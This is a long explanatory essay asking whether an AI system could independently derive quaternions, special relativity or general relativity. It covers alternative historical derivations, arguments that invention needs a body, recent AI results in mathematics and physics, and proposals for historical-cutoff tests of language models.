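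A program could get past some of these choices by itself. It could try three units, fail, and move on to four. Giving up the commutative law was hard for Hamilton because all the numbers he knew obeyed it, but a program that fills in all nine boxes separately never assumes it. *Hamilton, the Quaternions, and Creativity* describes a similar method for people, which is to list the properties of complex numbers and ask of each, "How might this be different?"

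It is harder to explain where the program's search criteria would come from. If it allowed zero divisors but required the commutative law, it could select a table with i² = j² = −1, ij = ji = k and k² = 1. If it required the rule about lengths but not the associative law, it might go on to the octonions, numbers with eight parts that Graves discovered within about two months of Hamilton's letter. The quaternions stand out because they are the largest system of this kind that keeps both the associative law and the rule about lengths (nLab, *quaternion*). Trying every table also soon becomes impractical. Five units would give 10¹⁶ tables, which would take more than 300 years to check at the same speed.

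### Special relativity, with and without light

Special relativity is about observers who move steadily relative to one another, such as a passenger on a train and someone on the platform. Suppose the person on the platform records an event at position x and time t. If the train is moving at speed v, then in Newton's physics the passenger's values for the same event are x′ = x − vt and t′ = t.

Albert Einstein replaced these formulas in 1905. He postulated that the laws of physics are the same for all such observers and that light in empty space has the same speed, c, for all of them. These postulates seem to conflict, because a passenger travelling in the same direction as a beam of light should find that it moves away more slowly. Einstein (1921), in *Relativity*, traced the apparent conflict to two assumptions from older physics, that everyone measures the same time between two events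 and the same length for a rigid object.

Suppose a lamp flashes in the middle of a carriage. The passenger says that the light reaches both ends at once. For the person on the platform, the light travels at the same speed in both directions, but the back of the carriage is moving towards it and the front is moving away, so it reaches the back first. If both are right about the speed of light, they must disagree about which events happen at the same time. Einstein worked out that the conversion has to be:

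x′ = (x − vt)/√(1 − v²/c²)

t′ = (t − vx/c²)/√(1 − v²/c²)

These are the Lorentz transformations. Hendrik Lorentz had already published them, but he regarded t′ as a mathematical aid, while Einstein took it to be the time on the passenger's clock.

Ignatowsky (1910), in *Some general remarks on the principle of relativity*, asked what would follow without the postulate about light. He kept the principle that no steadily moving observer is special. He also assumed that space is the same everywhere and in every direction, and that if the train moves at v relative to the platform, the platform moves at −v relative to the train. Pelissetto and Testa (2015), in *Getting the Lorentz transformations without requiring an invariant speed*, give a shorter version of his argument, which goes roughly like this:

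1. Steady motion for one observer must be steady motion for the other. So x′ and t′ can contain only x and t multiplied by fixed numbers, with no squares or other powers.
2. A passenger sitting at x′ = 0 is at x = vt according to the platform. So x′ = p(x − vt), where p may depend on the speed.
3. Neither observer is special, so each must find the other's clocks and measuring rods altered in the same way. It follows that t has the same multiplier in t′ as x has in x′. So t′ = p(t − nvx), where n might also depend on the speed.
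4. Convert from the platform to a train moving at u, and then to something moving at w relative to the train. The multiplier of x now contains the factor 1 + nuw, with the n that belongs to u. The multiplier of t contains the same factor with the n that belongs to w. By step 3 the multipliers must be equal, so n is the same for every speed.
5. Converting to the train and back again must change nothing. This requires p²(1 − nv²) = 1.

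The result is:

x′ = (x − vt)/√(1 − nv²)

t′ = (t − nvx)/√(1 − nv²)

Everything is now fixed except the constant n. If n = 0, these are Newton's formulas, and if n = 1/c², they are the Lorentz transformations. The speeds u and w combine to (u + w)/(1 + nuw). When n = 1/c², combining c with any smaller speed still gives c, so the derivation yields an unchanging speed without assuming one.

A negative n is also mathematically possible. Ignatowsky thought an experiment would have to determine the sign of n, but Pelissetto and Testa reject negative values as unphysical. If n were −1/c², for example, two forward boosts of 2c would combine into a backward boost of 4c/3.

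To find n, Ignatowsky used the known shape of the electric field around a moving charge. *A Discussion of Special Relativity* (2012) mentions some critics' objection that he therefore needed Einstein's second postulate after all. He did need an experimental fact, but he could have used any phenomenon that revealed n, and he suggested measuring the length of a moving rod. In discussing a later derivation of the same kind by Jean-Marc Lévy-Leblond, *Convergences and Divergences* (2025) rightly says that the postulate about light is unnecessary as an axiom, but that the relativity principle alone doesn't imply it.

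Ignatowsky's argument also had a gap, since he treated it as obvious that the platform moves at −v relative to the train. According to *Limiting velocity and generalized Lorentz trasformations* (2025), several of his successors also assumed this without proof, until Carlo Cattaneo showed how to derive it. Filling the gap changed how many assumptions the argument needs but left the formulas unchanged.

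### Einstein's search for a theory of gravity

Special relativity doesn't cover gravity. Newton's gravity acts instantly over any distance, but observers in relative motion disagree about which events happen at the same instant. Einstein first tried to adapt Newton's theory, keeping its description of gravity as a single number at each point in space. *Einstein's impact on the physics of the twentieth century* (Giulini and Straumann, 2006) explains that a body moving sideways would then fall slightly more slowly than one dropped from rest, by a factor of 1 − v²/c². The difference is tiny at ordinary speeds, but it conflicted with the old finding that all bodies fall at the same rate, so Einstein abandoned the idea.

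Einstein found a better starting point in 1907, when he realised that a person in free fall does not feel their weight. Acceleration can produce the same effects as gravity, and falling can cancel them. By 1912 he had concluded that gravity bends light and slows clocks. He then saw that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces, which he did not know, and asked his friend Marcel Grossmann for help.

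*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses this history to argue that language models cannot make such a leap. It describes how close Einstein and Grossmann came in 1913. Grossmann had identified the right measure of curvature, and they had an equation very similar to the final one. They rejected it because they mistakenly thought it failed to reproduce Newton's law where gravity is weak and unchanging. They had assumed that such a field would affect only time and leave space flat.

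Einstein went back to physical requirements, such as the conservation of energy, and he and Grossmann published a different set of equations. These fared badly with Mercury, whose orbit slowly turns by 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. The 1913 equations accounted for only five-twelfths of this, or about 18 seconds. Einstein defended them for two years before he returned to the curvature approach. In November 1915 he presented four papers in four weeks. The third explained Mercury's orbit, and the fourth, on 25 November, contained the final equations, which physicists often write as:

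Rᵢₖ − ½gᵢₖR = −κTᵢₖ

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy present.

### Other routes to the same equations

The mathematician David Hilbert was working on the same problem in Göttingen. He used a variational method, which finds a law by requiring that small changes make no difference to some total. Light obeys a law of this kind when it takes the quickest path between two points, since shifting that path slightly hardly changes the travel time. Hilbert added up the curvature R over all of space and time, together with a term for matter, and required that small changes in the geometry leave the total unchanged. Einstein's equations follow from this without any need to imagine a person falling. But Hilbert had heard Einstein lecture in Göttingen that summer and took from him the idea that gravity is geometry. Historians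 still argue about how complete Hilbert's equations were before he saw Einstein's.

Particle physicists later found a route that starts from special relativity instead of geometry. They ask what sort of field could carry gravity. The simplest has spin 0, which means it is a single number at each point, but Giulini and Straumann point out that it would not bend light passing the Sun and would turn Mercury's orbit the wrong way. A spin-1 field, like electromagnetism, makes like charges repel. Reversing a sign makes masses attract, but it also allows the field's energy to fall without limit, which could make the theory unstable. The next candidate is a spin-2 field.

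The simplest spin-2 theory also fails, because matter would have to conserve its energy and momentum without exchanging any with gravity. Gravity would then have no effect on a flowing liquid. To repair the theory, physicists count gravity's own energy as a source of gravity. This adds a term to the theory, and *Beyond the Cosmological Standard Model* (2014) shows that the new term carries energy that also has to count. Each correction requires another, and together they add up to Einstein's equations. In 1970 Stanley Deser found a compact way to do the whole calculation.

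Pitts (2016), in *Historical and Philosophical Insights about General Relativity and Space-time from Particle Physics*, argues that these physicists unknowingly reinvented the physical approach Einstein was following in 1913. They succeeded mainly because they added a requirement he lacked, that no part of the field may have negative energy. If Pitts is right, Einstein could have reached his equations by the approach that seemed to have misled him.

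Physicists still dispute how much this derivation proves. *Energy-Momentum of the Gravitational Field* (2008) reports Thanu Padmanabhan's objection that all such derivations rely on extra assumptions that amount to treating gravity as geometry. Deser replied in *Gravity from self-interaction redux* (2009) that his critics had too narrow a view of how a field can act on itself. *Causality as a guiding principle for physics beyond General Relativity* (2025) concludes that Deser showed that the construction works, but not that it is the only one possible.

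Pitts also describes rival theories in which the particle that carries gravity has a very small mass. Physicists thought they had ruled these out in the early 1970s, but work since 2010 has revived some of them. A machine that derived one of them instead of Einstein's equations would not necessarily have reasoned badly, since the theory might fit the evidence almost as well.

People who reach the same equations by different routes may also understand them differently. *Time and causality in quantum gravity* (2026) argues that the spin-2 route reproduces the behaviour of Einstein's gravity but not its full connection to the geometry of space and time. Someone who took this route could predict Mercury's orbit as well as Einstein did and still think of space as flat. Giulini and Straumann reply that the flat background is unobservable, so a physicist can drop it and read the theory geometrically.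 A test that checked only the equations would not show whether a machine had taken this further step.

### Were the other routes found with hindsight?

Most of these derivations came from people who already knew what they were trying to derive. Ignatowsky had read Einstein and Hermann Minkowski, and the particle physicists knew general relativity before they derived it again. Whoever programs the search for quaternion tables knows that signed units will be enough. Giulini and Straumann quote Einstein's remark that a finished discovery looks almost obvious and any intelligent student can follow it, but only someone who has spent years searching in the dark knows what finding it was like.

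Hindsight is a serious problem for the claim that relativity was easy to discover, but much less of a problem for the claim that the human route was not the only one, because an argument is no less valid when its author knew the conclusion in advance. Whether anyone would have found the other routes unaided is a separate question. Giulini and Straumann think others would have reached general relativity by the spin-2 route if Einstein had left physics in 1912, though much later. This is an informed guess, and the delay they expect suggests Einstein's route was a good one.

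Ignatowsky's derivation is a useful case because its premises are so old. Galileo described in 1632 how someone below deck cannot tell whether a ship is at rest or moving steadily, and a good school pupil could do the algebra. Earlier experiments had even provided evidence about n. The formula for combining speeds predicts that flowing water carries light along at the water's full speed if n = 0 and at about 0.44 of that speed if n = 1/c². Hippolyte Fizeau found in 1851 that the fraction was about half, and in 1886 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley measured it more accurately as 0.43.

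Yet nobody made the argument before 1905. Physicists already explained Fizeau's result by saying that water partly drags along the ether, the medium in which they thought light travelled. *Relativity without tears* (2007) adds that belief in the ether made Einstein's postulate about light seem unsurprising at the time, while students today have no such reason to accept it and may find Ignatowsky's approach more natural. So which derivation is easiest depends partly on what a person already believes.

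People found it hard to doubt that t′ = t, just as Hamilton found it hard to doubt that ij = ji. A program that wrote down the most general conversion allowed by step 1 would include x in the formula for t′ from the start, so it might avoid the obstacle that held people up for centuries. But a program that left every assumption open would have far too many possibilities to search, so it would need some way to decide which assumptions to keep. Hamilton kept the law of the moduli and Einstein kept the relativity principle, and much of each derivation followed from that choice.

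### What "without prior knowledge" can mean

People who ask a machine to derive relativity "without prior knowledge" may mean very different things. The mildest meaning is that the machine hasn't seen the answer but may know everything else the discoverer knew. Hamilton was in this position when he discovered quaternions. He knew complex numbers well and had written about them, and he thanked John Warren for an 1828 book on their geometry and Graves for years of helpful letters.

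Even this version requires a decision about what counts as the answer. Euler's formula for sums of four squares was already in print when Hamilton was looking for quaternions. Hamilton didn't know it until Graves pointed it out to him afterwards, but it might well be in a model's training texts even if they all date from before 1843. The Lorentz transformations are a more awkward case, since they were in print before Einstein's 1905 paper. If the equations are the answer, they have to be removed from the training texts. If the answer is Einstein's understanding of time, the equations could stay in, but an examiner would need to ask the machine for more than equations.

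A stricter meaning is that the machine knows nothing of the field. It might know arithmetic but not complex numbers, or everyday motion but not electromagnetism. It could still follow Ignatowsky's argument until it had to find n, but Einstein's 1905 argument would lose its second postulate. Einstein came closest to this position in 1912, when he needed a geometry he had never learned, but he did not invent it. Bernhard Riemann and others had developed it decades earlier, and Grossmann knew where to find it.

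Blaise Pascal may be a better example. His sister wrote that their father kept mathematics books from him as a boy, and that at twelve he worked out on his own that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. He called lines "bars" and circles "rounds" because he did not know the proper words. The story may be exaggerated, but even in her version, Pascal had asked what geometry was, and his father had told him that it was about making accurate figures and finding the proportions between them.

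The most extreme meaning is that the machine starts with no concepts at all, not even numbers, lengths, times or the idea of a proof. The table search would fail this test because the programmer tells the computer what a unit is, what multiplication is and which laws to check. Every human discoverer would fail it too. Hamilton and Einstein had language, schooling and centuries of other people's mathematics, and Pascal had at least the language. If starting with concepts from other people means that a machine hasn't derived a result, then Hamilton, Einstein and Pascal didn't derive theirs either.

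## Does inventing a theory need a body or some other human faculty?

Besides having inherited concepts, Hamilton, Einstein and Pascal could all recombine ideas freely, had spent their infancy watching and handling objects, and had bodies that could fall. Different writers have claimed that each of these three things is necessary for inventing a theory. The best-known argument that a language model could not have invented general relativity is based on the claim about bodies.

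### Combining ideas

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John", a property they called systematicity. A system that stores symbols for John, Mary and loving, and arranges them by rules, has this property automatically, because whatever can build one arrangement can build the other. But a neural network might have a separate unit for each thought, and nothing in its design would guarantee that it had both. If the network did contain structured symbols, Fodor and Pylyshyn said, it would only be a new way of building a classical symbol system.

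Paul Smolensky replied that a network can represent structure without containing separate symbols. For a simple example, let John be (1, 2) and Mary be (3, 1). To mark the one who loves, write the pair twice. To mark the one who is loved, write it twice and reverse the signs the second time. Then add the results:

John loves Mary: (1, 2, 1, 2) + (3, 1, −3, −1) = (4, 3, −2, 1)

Mary loves John: (3, 1, 3, 1) + (1, 2, −1, −2) = (4, 3, 2, −1)

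No part of (4, 3, −2, 1) is a symbol for John, but the network can still work out who does the loving by adding the two halves and dividing by two, which gives (1, 2). Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that nothing forces a network to use such a code. They were right, so what networks learn is an empirical question.

The first results supported the critics. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to follow commands such as "walk twice", but taught them "jump" only by itself. The networks then correctly followed only about 1% of new commands such as "jump twice". In 2023 the same researchers trained a transformer on a long series of small invented languages, so that it practised combining words it had just learned. It then scored roughly 80% on a new language, about the same as people, although it had no built-in symbol system.

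Language models still have weaknesses. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. Models could usually reverse such a fact when it was in the prompt, so the difficulty was mainly in recalling it.

In any case, systematicity can't explain invention. A theorem prover has it perfectly, and nobody expects a theorem prover to come up with relativity.

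### What babies know

Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues argued more broadly in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017) that people learn quickly because they build models of what causes what, and because infants already have some "core knowledge" of objects and other people. For example, babies a few months old look longer when a solid object seems to pass through another. The researchers contrasted this with a network that learned the video game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. The network had about 500 times as much practice as the person it was compared with and still did much worse. A person could also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, while the network would need retraining.

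Both contrasts have weakened. In 2021 a system called EfficientZero learned to predict the consequences of its own moves. After only two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was higher than that of human testers. Anyone can also give a language model a new goal in a sentence. EfficientZero's success partly supports Lake and colleagues because it depended on a model of the game, but the system learned that model and did not start with knowledge of objects.

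Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta tested the claim about core knowledge in 2025. Their network, V-JEPA, learned by predicting missing parts of ordinary videos. They then showed it pairs of videos, one physically possible and one impossible. In one test, its predictions were worse for the impossible video in 98% of the pairs. *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* argues that the network might be detecting unusual patterns of movement rather than violations of physics, since an object that vanishes and reappears elsewhere also moves in an unusual way. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers flipped videos, because a falling ball is still physically possible in a mirror image but not upside down. On one set of videos, V-JEPA's errors increased for the upside-down versions but not for the mirror images. So it had learned something about gravity, though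 perhaps only that things in videos tend to move downwards.

These experiments suggest that a system can acquire some core knowledge without having it built in. They provide less evidence about invention. The knowledge people start with may even get in the way of inventing relativity, as the assumption that everyone measures the same time did.

### Thinking without senses

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus argued that intelligence depends on having needs and a body. Someone who recognises a chair sees something to sit on rather than checking a list of features, and a chair is something to sit on only for a creature that gets tired and whose knees bend the right way. Dreyfus doubted that programmers could ever write all such knowledge down as rules. He was right about the programs of his day, but language models have since picked up a great deal of it from text written by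 people with bodies, without anyone writing the rules.

*Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a more limited claim. People imagine physical events using what they have seen and felt, while language models have only symbols. According to the paper, this explains why models can manage abstract problems but make mistakes about physical causes, and why a model's lines of thought can contradict each other. However, the research it relies on for mistakes about physical causes dates from 2020, and models have changed a great deal since then.

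David Chalmers takes the opposite view to Dreyfus in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023). He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had senses but could still do arithmetic, follow a proof and think about its own existence. If such a thinker is possible, thinking in general does not require sensing, although some thoughts might, such as those about what red looks like.

Nobody has met a pure thinker, and a critic can say that we only seem able to imagine one. Chalmers's exception matters little for relativity, because the theory is about distances, times and accelerations, and its claims about them don't depend on how they feel or look. Nicholas Saunderson, who went blind at about age one, lectured on optics at Cambridge in the early eighteenth century. He had other senses, so he wasn't a pure thinker, but he could explain the theory of light with no memory of seeing it.

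### The falling man

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doesn't claim that all thinking needs a body. He accepts that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity from them. His argument is about where the assumptions came from:

1. Newton's theory faced no crisis in the data, so nobody could have reached general relativity by generalising from observations.
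2. Axioms are starting points, so nobody can deduce them.
3. Einstein must therefore have reached his axioms by abduction, which means inferring a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact.
4. His abduction drew on imagined bodily experience.
5. Language models have no such experience to draw on.
6. Therefore language models cannot make the jump to new axioms.

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce explained the three kinds of inference with a bag of beans. If all the beans in the bag are white and we take some out, we can deduce that those beans are white. If we take out handful after handful and every bean is white, we can infer by induction that all the beans in the bag are white. If we know that the bag holds only white beans and find some white beans on the table, we can guess by abduction, perhaps wrongly, that they came from the bag.

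The first premise is mostly true. By 1907 experiments had confirmed to very high precision that all bodies fall at the same rate, and astronomers had tried to explain Mercury's orbit by an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. Zahavy concludes that a machine trained to reduce its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. But a contradiction between theories can also show that something is wrong, and Newton's instantaneous gravity contradicted special relativity. Zahavy says that an AI could spot such a contradiction, much as it spots a bug in a program. He replies, correctly, that finding a contradiction is not the same as fixing it, but the contradiction still gave the search for a new theory a starting point. The training argument also applies only during training. A trained model working on a problem can look for contradictions whether or not its training data contained errors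 about Mercury.

The second premise is true only within a given theory, since the axioms of one theory can be theorems of another. Einstein took as a starting point that gravity acts on all bodies in the same proportion to their inertia. In 1964 Steven Weinberg derived this from special relativity and quantum mechanics, given that a massless spin-2 particle carries gravity. Someone still has to propose the spin-2 particle, so this route still requires a jump, but in a different place. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, report that another critic of Zahavy, Zheng-Xin, has made a similar objection using Richard Feynman's version of the spin-2 argument.

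It is easy to accept that Einstein used abduction, because the word covers so much. Peirce's pattern describes when a hypothesis is worth considering, but not how anyone thinks of it. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy therefore divides abduction into two kinds. The first is choosing among existing explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a known disease, and Zahavy accepts that language models can do this. His claim is about the second kind, "manipulative" abduction, in which someone acts out a situation, physically or in imagination, and so invents an explanation for which there are no words yet. His examples are Einstein and Archimedes, who according to legend understood buoyancy when he felt the water rise in his bath.

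*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) tests a small part of such a jump, giving up the answer that comes most naturally. In its simplest problem, a hidden set contains one marked item, and an operation on the set leaves that item alone and undoes itself when done twice. The natural answer is that the set contains only the marked item. But if the operation must change something and the set has at most three items, it must have exactly three, the marked one and two others that swap places. On longer problems of this kind, three of the fourteen models tested gave the natural answer 106 times out of 108 without the extra conditions, and the correct unusual answer 159 times out of 162 with them. These models can abandon a default when given conditions that rule it out. The experiment does not test whether they can come up with such conditions themselves,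 as Einstein had to.

### Did Einstein need to feel it?

The evidence for the fourth premise comes largely from Einstein. He said the happiest thought of his life was that a man falling from a roof would not feel his own weight. *Einstein World Models* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) quotes his letter to the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, in which he described the elements of his thinking as "visual and some of muscular type" and said that words came later. But Hadamard published the letter in 1945, nearly forty years after the happiest thought, and people can be wrong about how they solved a problem even half an hour earlier, as Maier's volunteers with the two cords were.

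Suppose Einstein's account is accurate. We can still ask what the falling man contributes to the argument. Say an object starts at height h₀ with upward speed u, and gravity pulls it down with acceleration g. Its height after time t is h₀ + ut − ½gt². A man who falls from rest at height s is at s − ½gt². The object's height above him is the difference:

(h₀ + ut − ½gt²) − (s − ½gt²) = (h₀ − s) + ut

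The g has disappeared, so for the falling man, the object moves at a steady speed, as if there were no gravity. This works for every object only because g is the same for all of them. If lead fell 1% faster than wood, a lead ball would gradually fall away below him. So the argument depends on a measured fact and some subtraction, neither of which involves sensation. Newton had already written in the *Principia* in 1687 that if a group of bodies all accelerate equally in the same direction, they move among themselves as though they were not accelerating.

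Einstein added the claim that the same holds for all of physics, including light and clocks. Bodily experience helps even less here, since nobody has felt light bend. According to Zahavy, Einstein wanted to extend the principle of relativity from steady motion to accelerated motion because he thought steadily moving observers should have no special status. That is a preference for a more general law, which a program could also have.

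Zahavy could reply that the image of falling made Einstein notice the importance of an old fact, which Newton's readers had missed for two centuries. That is quite likely, but it shows only that bodily imagination was a useful guide for Einstein, while the conclusion requires it to be the only possible guide.

### From one discovery to all discoveries

Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, accepts that a body can help a thinker reach new hypotheses, but denies that every new hypothesis requires one. He argues that a good diagram can serve the same purpose by making a hidden relation visible. His example is from July 2026, when someone showed the language model Claude Fable 5 a figure about the lasting effects of gravitational waves and asked it to search for similar-looking images. The model found that astronomers draw similar patterns when they map unseen mass from the distorted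 shapes of galaxies, and proposed that the two fields use equivalent mathematics. The proposal then passed some mathematical checks. However, this is a single case in which a person supplied the search strategy, the checks took place in the same project, and nobody has independently replicated the result.

Balani and Panda's counterexample is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900, without using bodily imagery, that matter exchanges energy with radiation in fixed amounts, E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h a new constant. They say he was trying to escape a prediction of classical physics that a hot object should give off infinite energy. Historians generally say that few physicists saw that prediction as a crisis in 1900, and that Planck was responding to new measurements of infrared radiation that the accepted formula did not fit. Einstein had no such conflict with data, so Planck is a less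 exact parallel, though he is still a counterexample to the claim that inventing a theory needs a body.

Paul Dirac's work in 1928 is closer to Einstein's. Relativity says that a particle moving along a line has an energy given by E² = p² + m², where p is its momentum, m is its mass and the speed of light is 1. Dirac wanted an equation for the electron that contained E itself and not its square. If E = αp + βm, then squaring gives:

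E² = α²p² + (αβ + βα)pm + β²m²

This agrees with relativity only if α² = β² = 1 and βα = −αβ. No ordinary numbers satisfy these conditions, so Dirac used matrices, which are square tables of numbers. He gave up the commutative law for much the same reason Hamilton had. His full equation accounted for the electron's spin, which he had not assumed. It also led him to predict a positively charged partner to the electron, which Carl Anderson found in 1932. Dirac may have pictured things as he worked, but his argument doesn't depend on how anything feels.

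Near the end of his paper, Zahavy concedes much of this. He limits his proposal about bodily simulation to the physical sciences and says that discoveries can also start from other strong intuitions, such as Kepler's belief that the Sun must be at the centre. *Einstein, Churchill, and AI* (Leslie, 2026) adds the example of Michael Faraday's religious conviction that nature's forces are fundamentally one. If a belief about the Sun can start a discovery as the falling man did for Einstein, a body is unnecessary. A thinker still needs some reason to try certain axioms before others and stick with them. A conviction can provide that, but it can also mislead, as when Einstein spent his last thirty years on a unified theory that never worked.

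Balani and Panda think a system will not abandon its rules unless its mistakes carry a physical penalty, and that a language model with fixed connections faces no such penalty. They also cite tests in which models' accuracy fell from 100% to 17% while the spread of probabilities over possible outputs, a measure of the models' uncertainty, hardly changed. This is a weakness, since a reasoner needs to notice when a problem is beyond its ability. But the search for quaternion tables rejects millions of bad tables without any physical penalty. A system needs a way to detect errors and a rule for acting on them, and it is unclear what a physical penalty would add.

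The fifth premise is also becoming less secure. Many current models take in images and video as well as text, and some operate robots. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found in tests that models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints themselves, but completed real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a separate trained controller. Nwadike and colleagues propose letting a language model request short videos of imagined scenes while it reasons. Even Zahavy asks for simulated worlds in which models can act, for example by cutting a lift's cable, rather than for physical bodies.

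### Asking the right question

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, agree with Zahavy that something is missing, but they look for it elsewhere. They sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories: new solutions or predictions, new equations or laws, and new frameworks that bring their own principles or mathematics. AI has made discoveries of the first kind, such as AlphaFold's predictions of how proteins fold, and of the second, such as a formula for the concentration of dark matter. They know of no AI discovery in the third category, where they put general relativity.

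They think the hard part is judging which question or principle is worth years of work. New ideas are easy to come up with, so they don't think the problem is a lack of creativity. They suggest that the best physicists have a "gut feeling" for this judgment but rarely write it down, so models have little of it to learn from. Training also pushes models towards answers that most experts would accept, while Einstein held on to an unpopular idea for years.

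Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives an example of how a poor question can limit what people learn from data. In 1849 William Farr found that cholera in London killed more people on low ground, and he blamed bad air that collected there. Low districts were also closer to the polluted Thames. A machine trained on Farr's records might have predicted the next outbreak very well, but it could not have found a germ in the water that nobody had recorded, and neither could people working only from his table. John Snow made progress by asking where the victims got their water and going to find out.

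An AI system that can choose what to measure could in principle do what Snow did. Current systems might not ask the right question, and Shalyt and colleagues are right that prediction alone does not show that they would. But the lack of an AI-made framework is weak evidence that machines cannot produce one, because only a handful of people in any century have done so and language models that can do serious research are very recent.

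### What systems without bodies have done

Mathematics is the best place to look for a system that resembles Chalmers's pure thinker. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A three-by-three grid with neighbouring points one unit apart has 12 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows. Shalyt and colleagues report that it combined techniques from two fields of mathematics. The same month, Noga Alon and other mathematicians published remarks on the result under a title that calls it a disproof. In July Anthropic's Fable produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed. The construction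 was obscure at first, but others then worked out the geometry behind it and generalised it.

Such abilities have grown quickly, as shown by results on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems in July 2025. After finding mistakes in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch issued a corrected version in June 2026 with 43 problems in Tier 4. QbitAI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on these and then solved the last one that no model had solved. The final answers can be checked, but a model can reach a correct answer through unsound steps.

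On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Passing this check is very strong evidence that a proof works, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs may contain errors, and outside mathematicians have had almost no time to examine them. According to The Next Web, one manuscript with a claimed proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, did not go through the standard procedure.

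These results do not directly refute Zahavy, who limits his claim about bodies to physics. In physics, OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) describes how researchers used GPT-5.2 Pro to help show that certain interactions between gravitons, the particles thought to carry gravity, can happen under some conditions, although physicists had long assumed they could not. GPT-5.2 Pro has no bodily experience of gravity, but the new result is within existing theory.

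Some evidence points the other way. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way. Still, the results fit Shalyt and colleagues' suggestion that these systems find judgement harder than technical work.

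None of the main results is a new framework. The Erdős and Jacobian results settled questions asked decades earlier, the FrontierMath problems came with answers from their authors, and the graviton result extended a known method. But it is easier to tell a solution from a framework afterwards. Hamilton, too, was only trying to solve a problem he had set himself when he found a new kind of algebra.

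## What would it show if a model trained on old texts derived relativity?

Researchers can test whether a machine can invent a framework by training it only on what was known before a discovery and then asking it to make that discovery. This is called a historical-cutoff test. Relativity is the favourite example, and a few people have already trained language models on old books to see how far the models get.

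### Where the idea came from

In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that current training produces models like the student he once was. He did very well at school and could predict what examiners would ask, but he found it hard to question what he had learned and turned out to be a mediocre researcher. He argues that we will get "a country of yes-men on servers". Copernicus, by contrast, proposed that the Earth orbits the Sun, which contradicted nearly everything he had read. Wolf suggests testing a model on a recent discovery that was not in its training data, to see whether it would begin to ask the right questions.

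Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made the proposal more specific. He raised the idea in a 2025 interview with *Time* and again at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis said a system that could do this would have artificial general intelligence, which he defines as the full range of human cognitive abilities.

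In May 2026 David Benrimoh, David Harel, Nace Mikus, Peter Stone and Ariel Rosenfeld published a protocol for what they call the Einstein Test. It goes like this:

1. The developers give a testing team the system's architecture, specification and training procedure.
2. An expert committee chooses a historical breakthrough that the system has not seen, and supplies a collection of everything known before it. The system can train on this collection and consult it during the test, and the testers check that it has no other source of knowledge.
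3. The testers tell the system which problems scientists faced at the time, without pointing to the facts that later turned out to matter.
4. Experts act as the system's research assistants. If it asks for an experiment that was possible at the time, they give it the result. If the experiment was not possible, they say so, and the system can design another one, which they then have to carry out.
5. The system continues until it claims to have succeeded or gives up. The testers check its answer and compare it with the historical discovery.

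The system passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better than it. Benrimoh and his colleagues leave the time limit and the number of discoveries for later experts to decide.

### What physicists already knew in 1911

By the end of 1911, special relativity had been in print for six years. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into one four-dimensional geometry in 1908. Einstein had published the idea behind his falling man, now called the equivalence principle, in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that starlight passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 0.83 seconds of arc. The mathematics of curved spaces and the puzzle of Mercury's orbit were both older than special relativity.

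A model that knew all this would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and find the equations, which took Einstein another four years. But it would not have to discover the equivalence principle, the step Zahavy thinks requires bodily experience, so a pass with a 1911 cutoff would leave much of his argument unrefuted. Testing that argument would require a cutoff before 1907, or before 1905 to also test whether a model could discover special relativity.

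### Models made from old books

Michael Hla has tried the experiment with GPT-1900, a small model with 3.3 billion parameters, or adjustable connections. He trained it on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He then trained it further with the help of modern models and used prompts that listed the assumptions it should suspect. Another model judged the answers. Hla reported partial successes but had doubts about what they showed.

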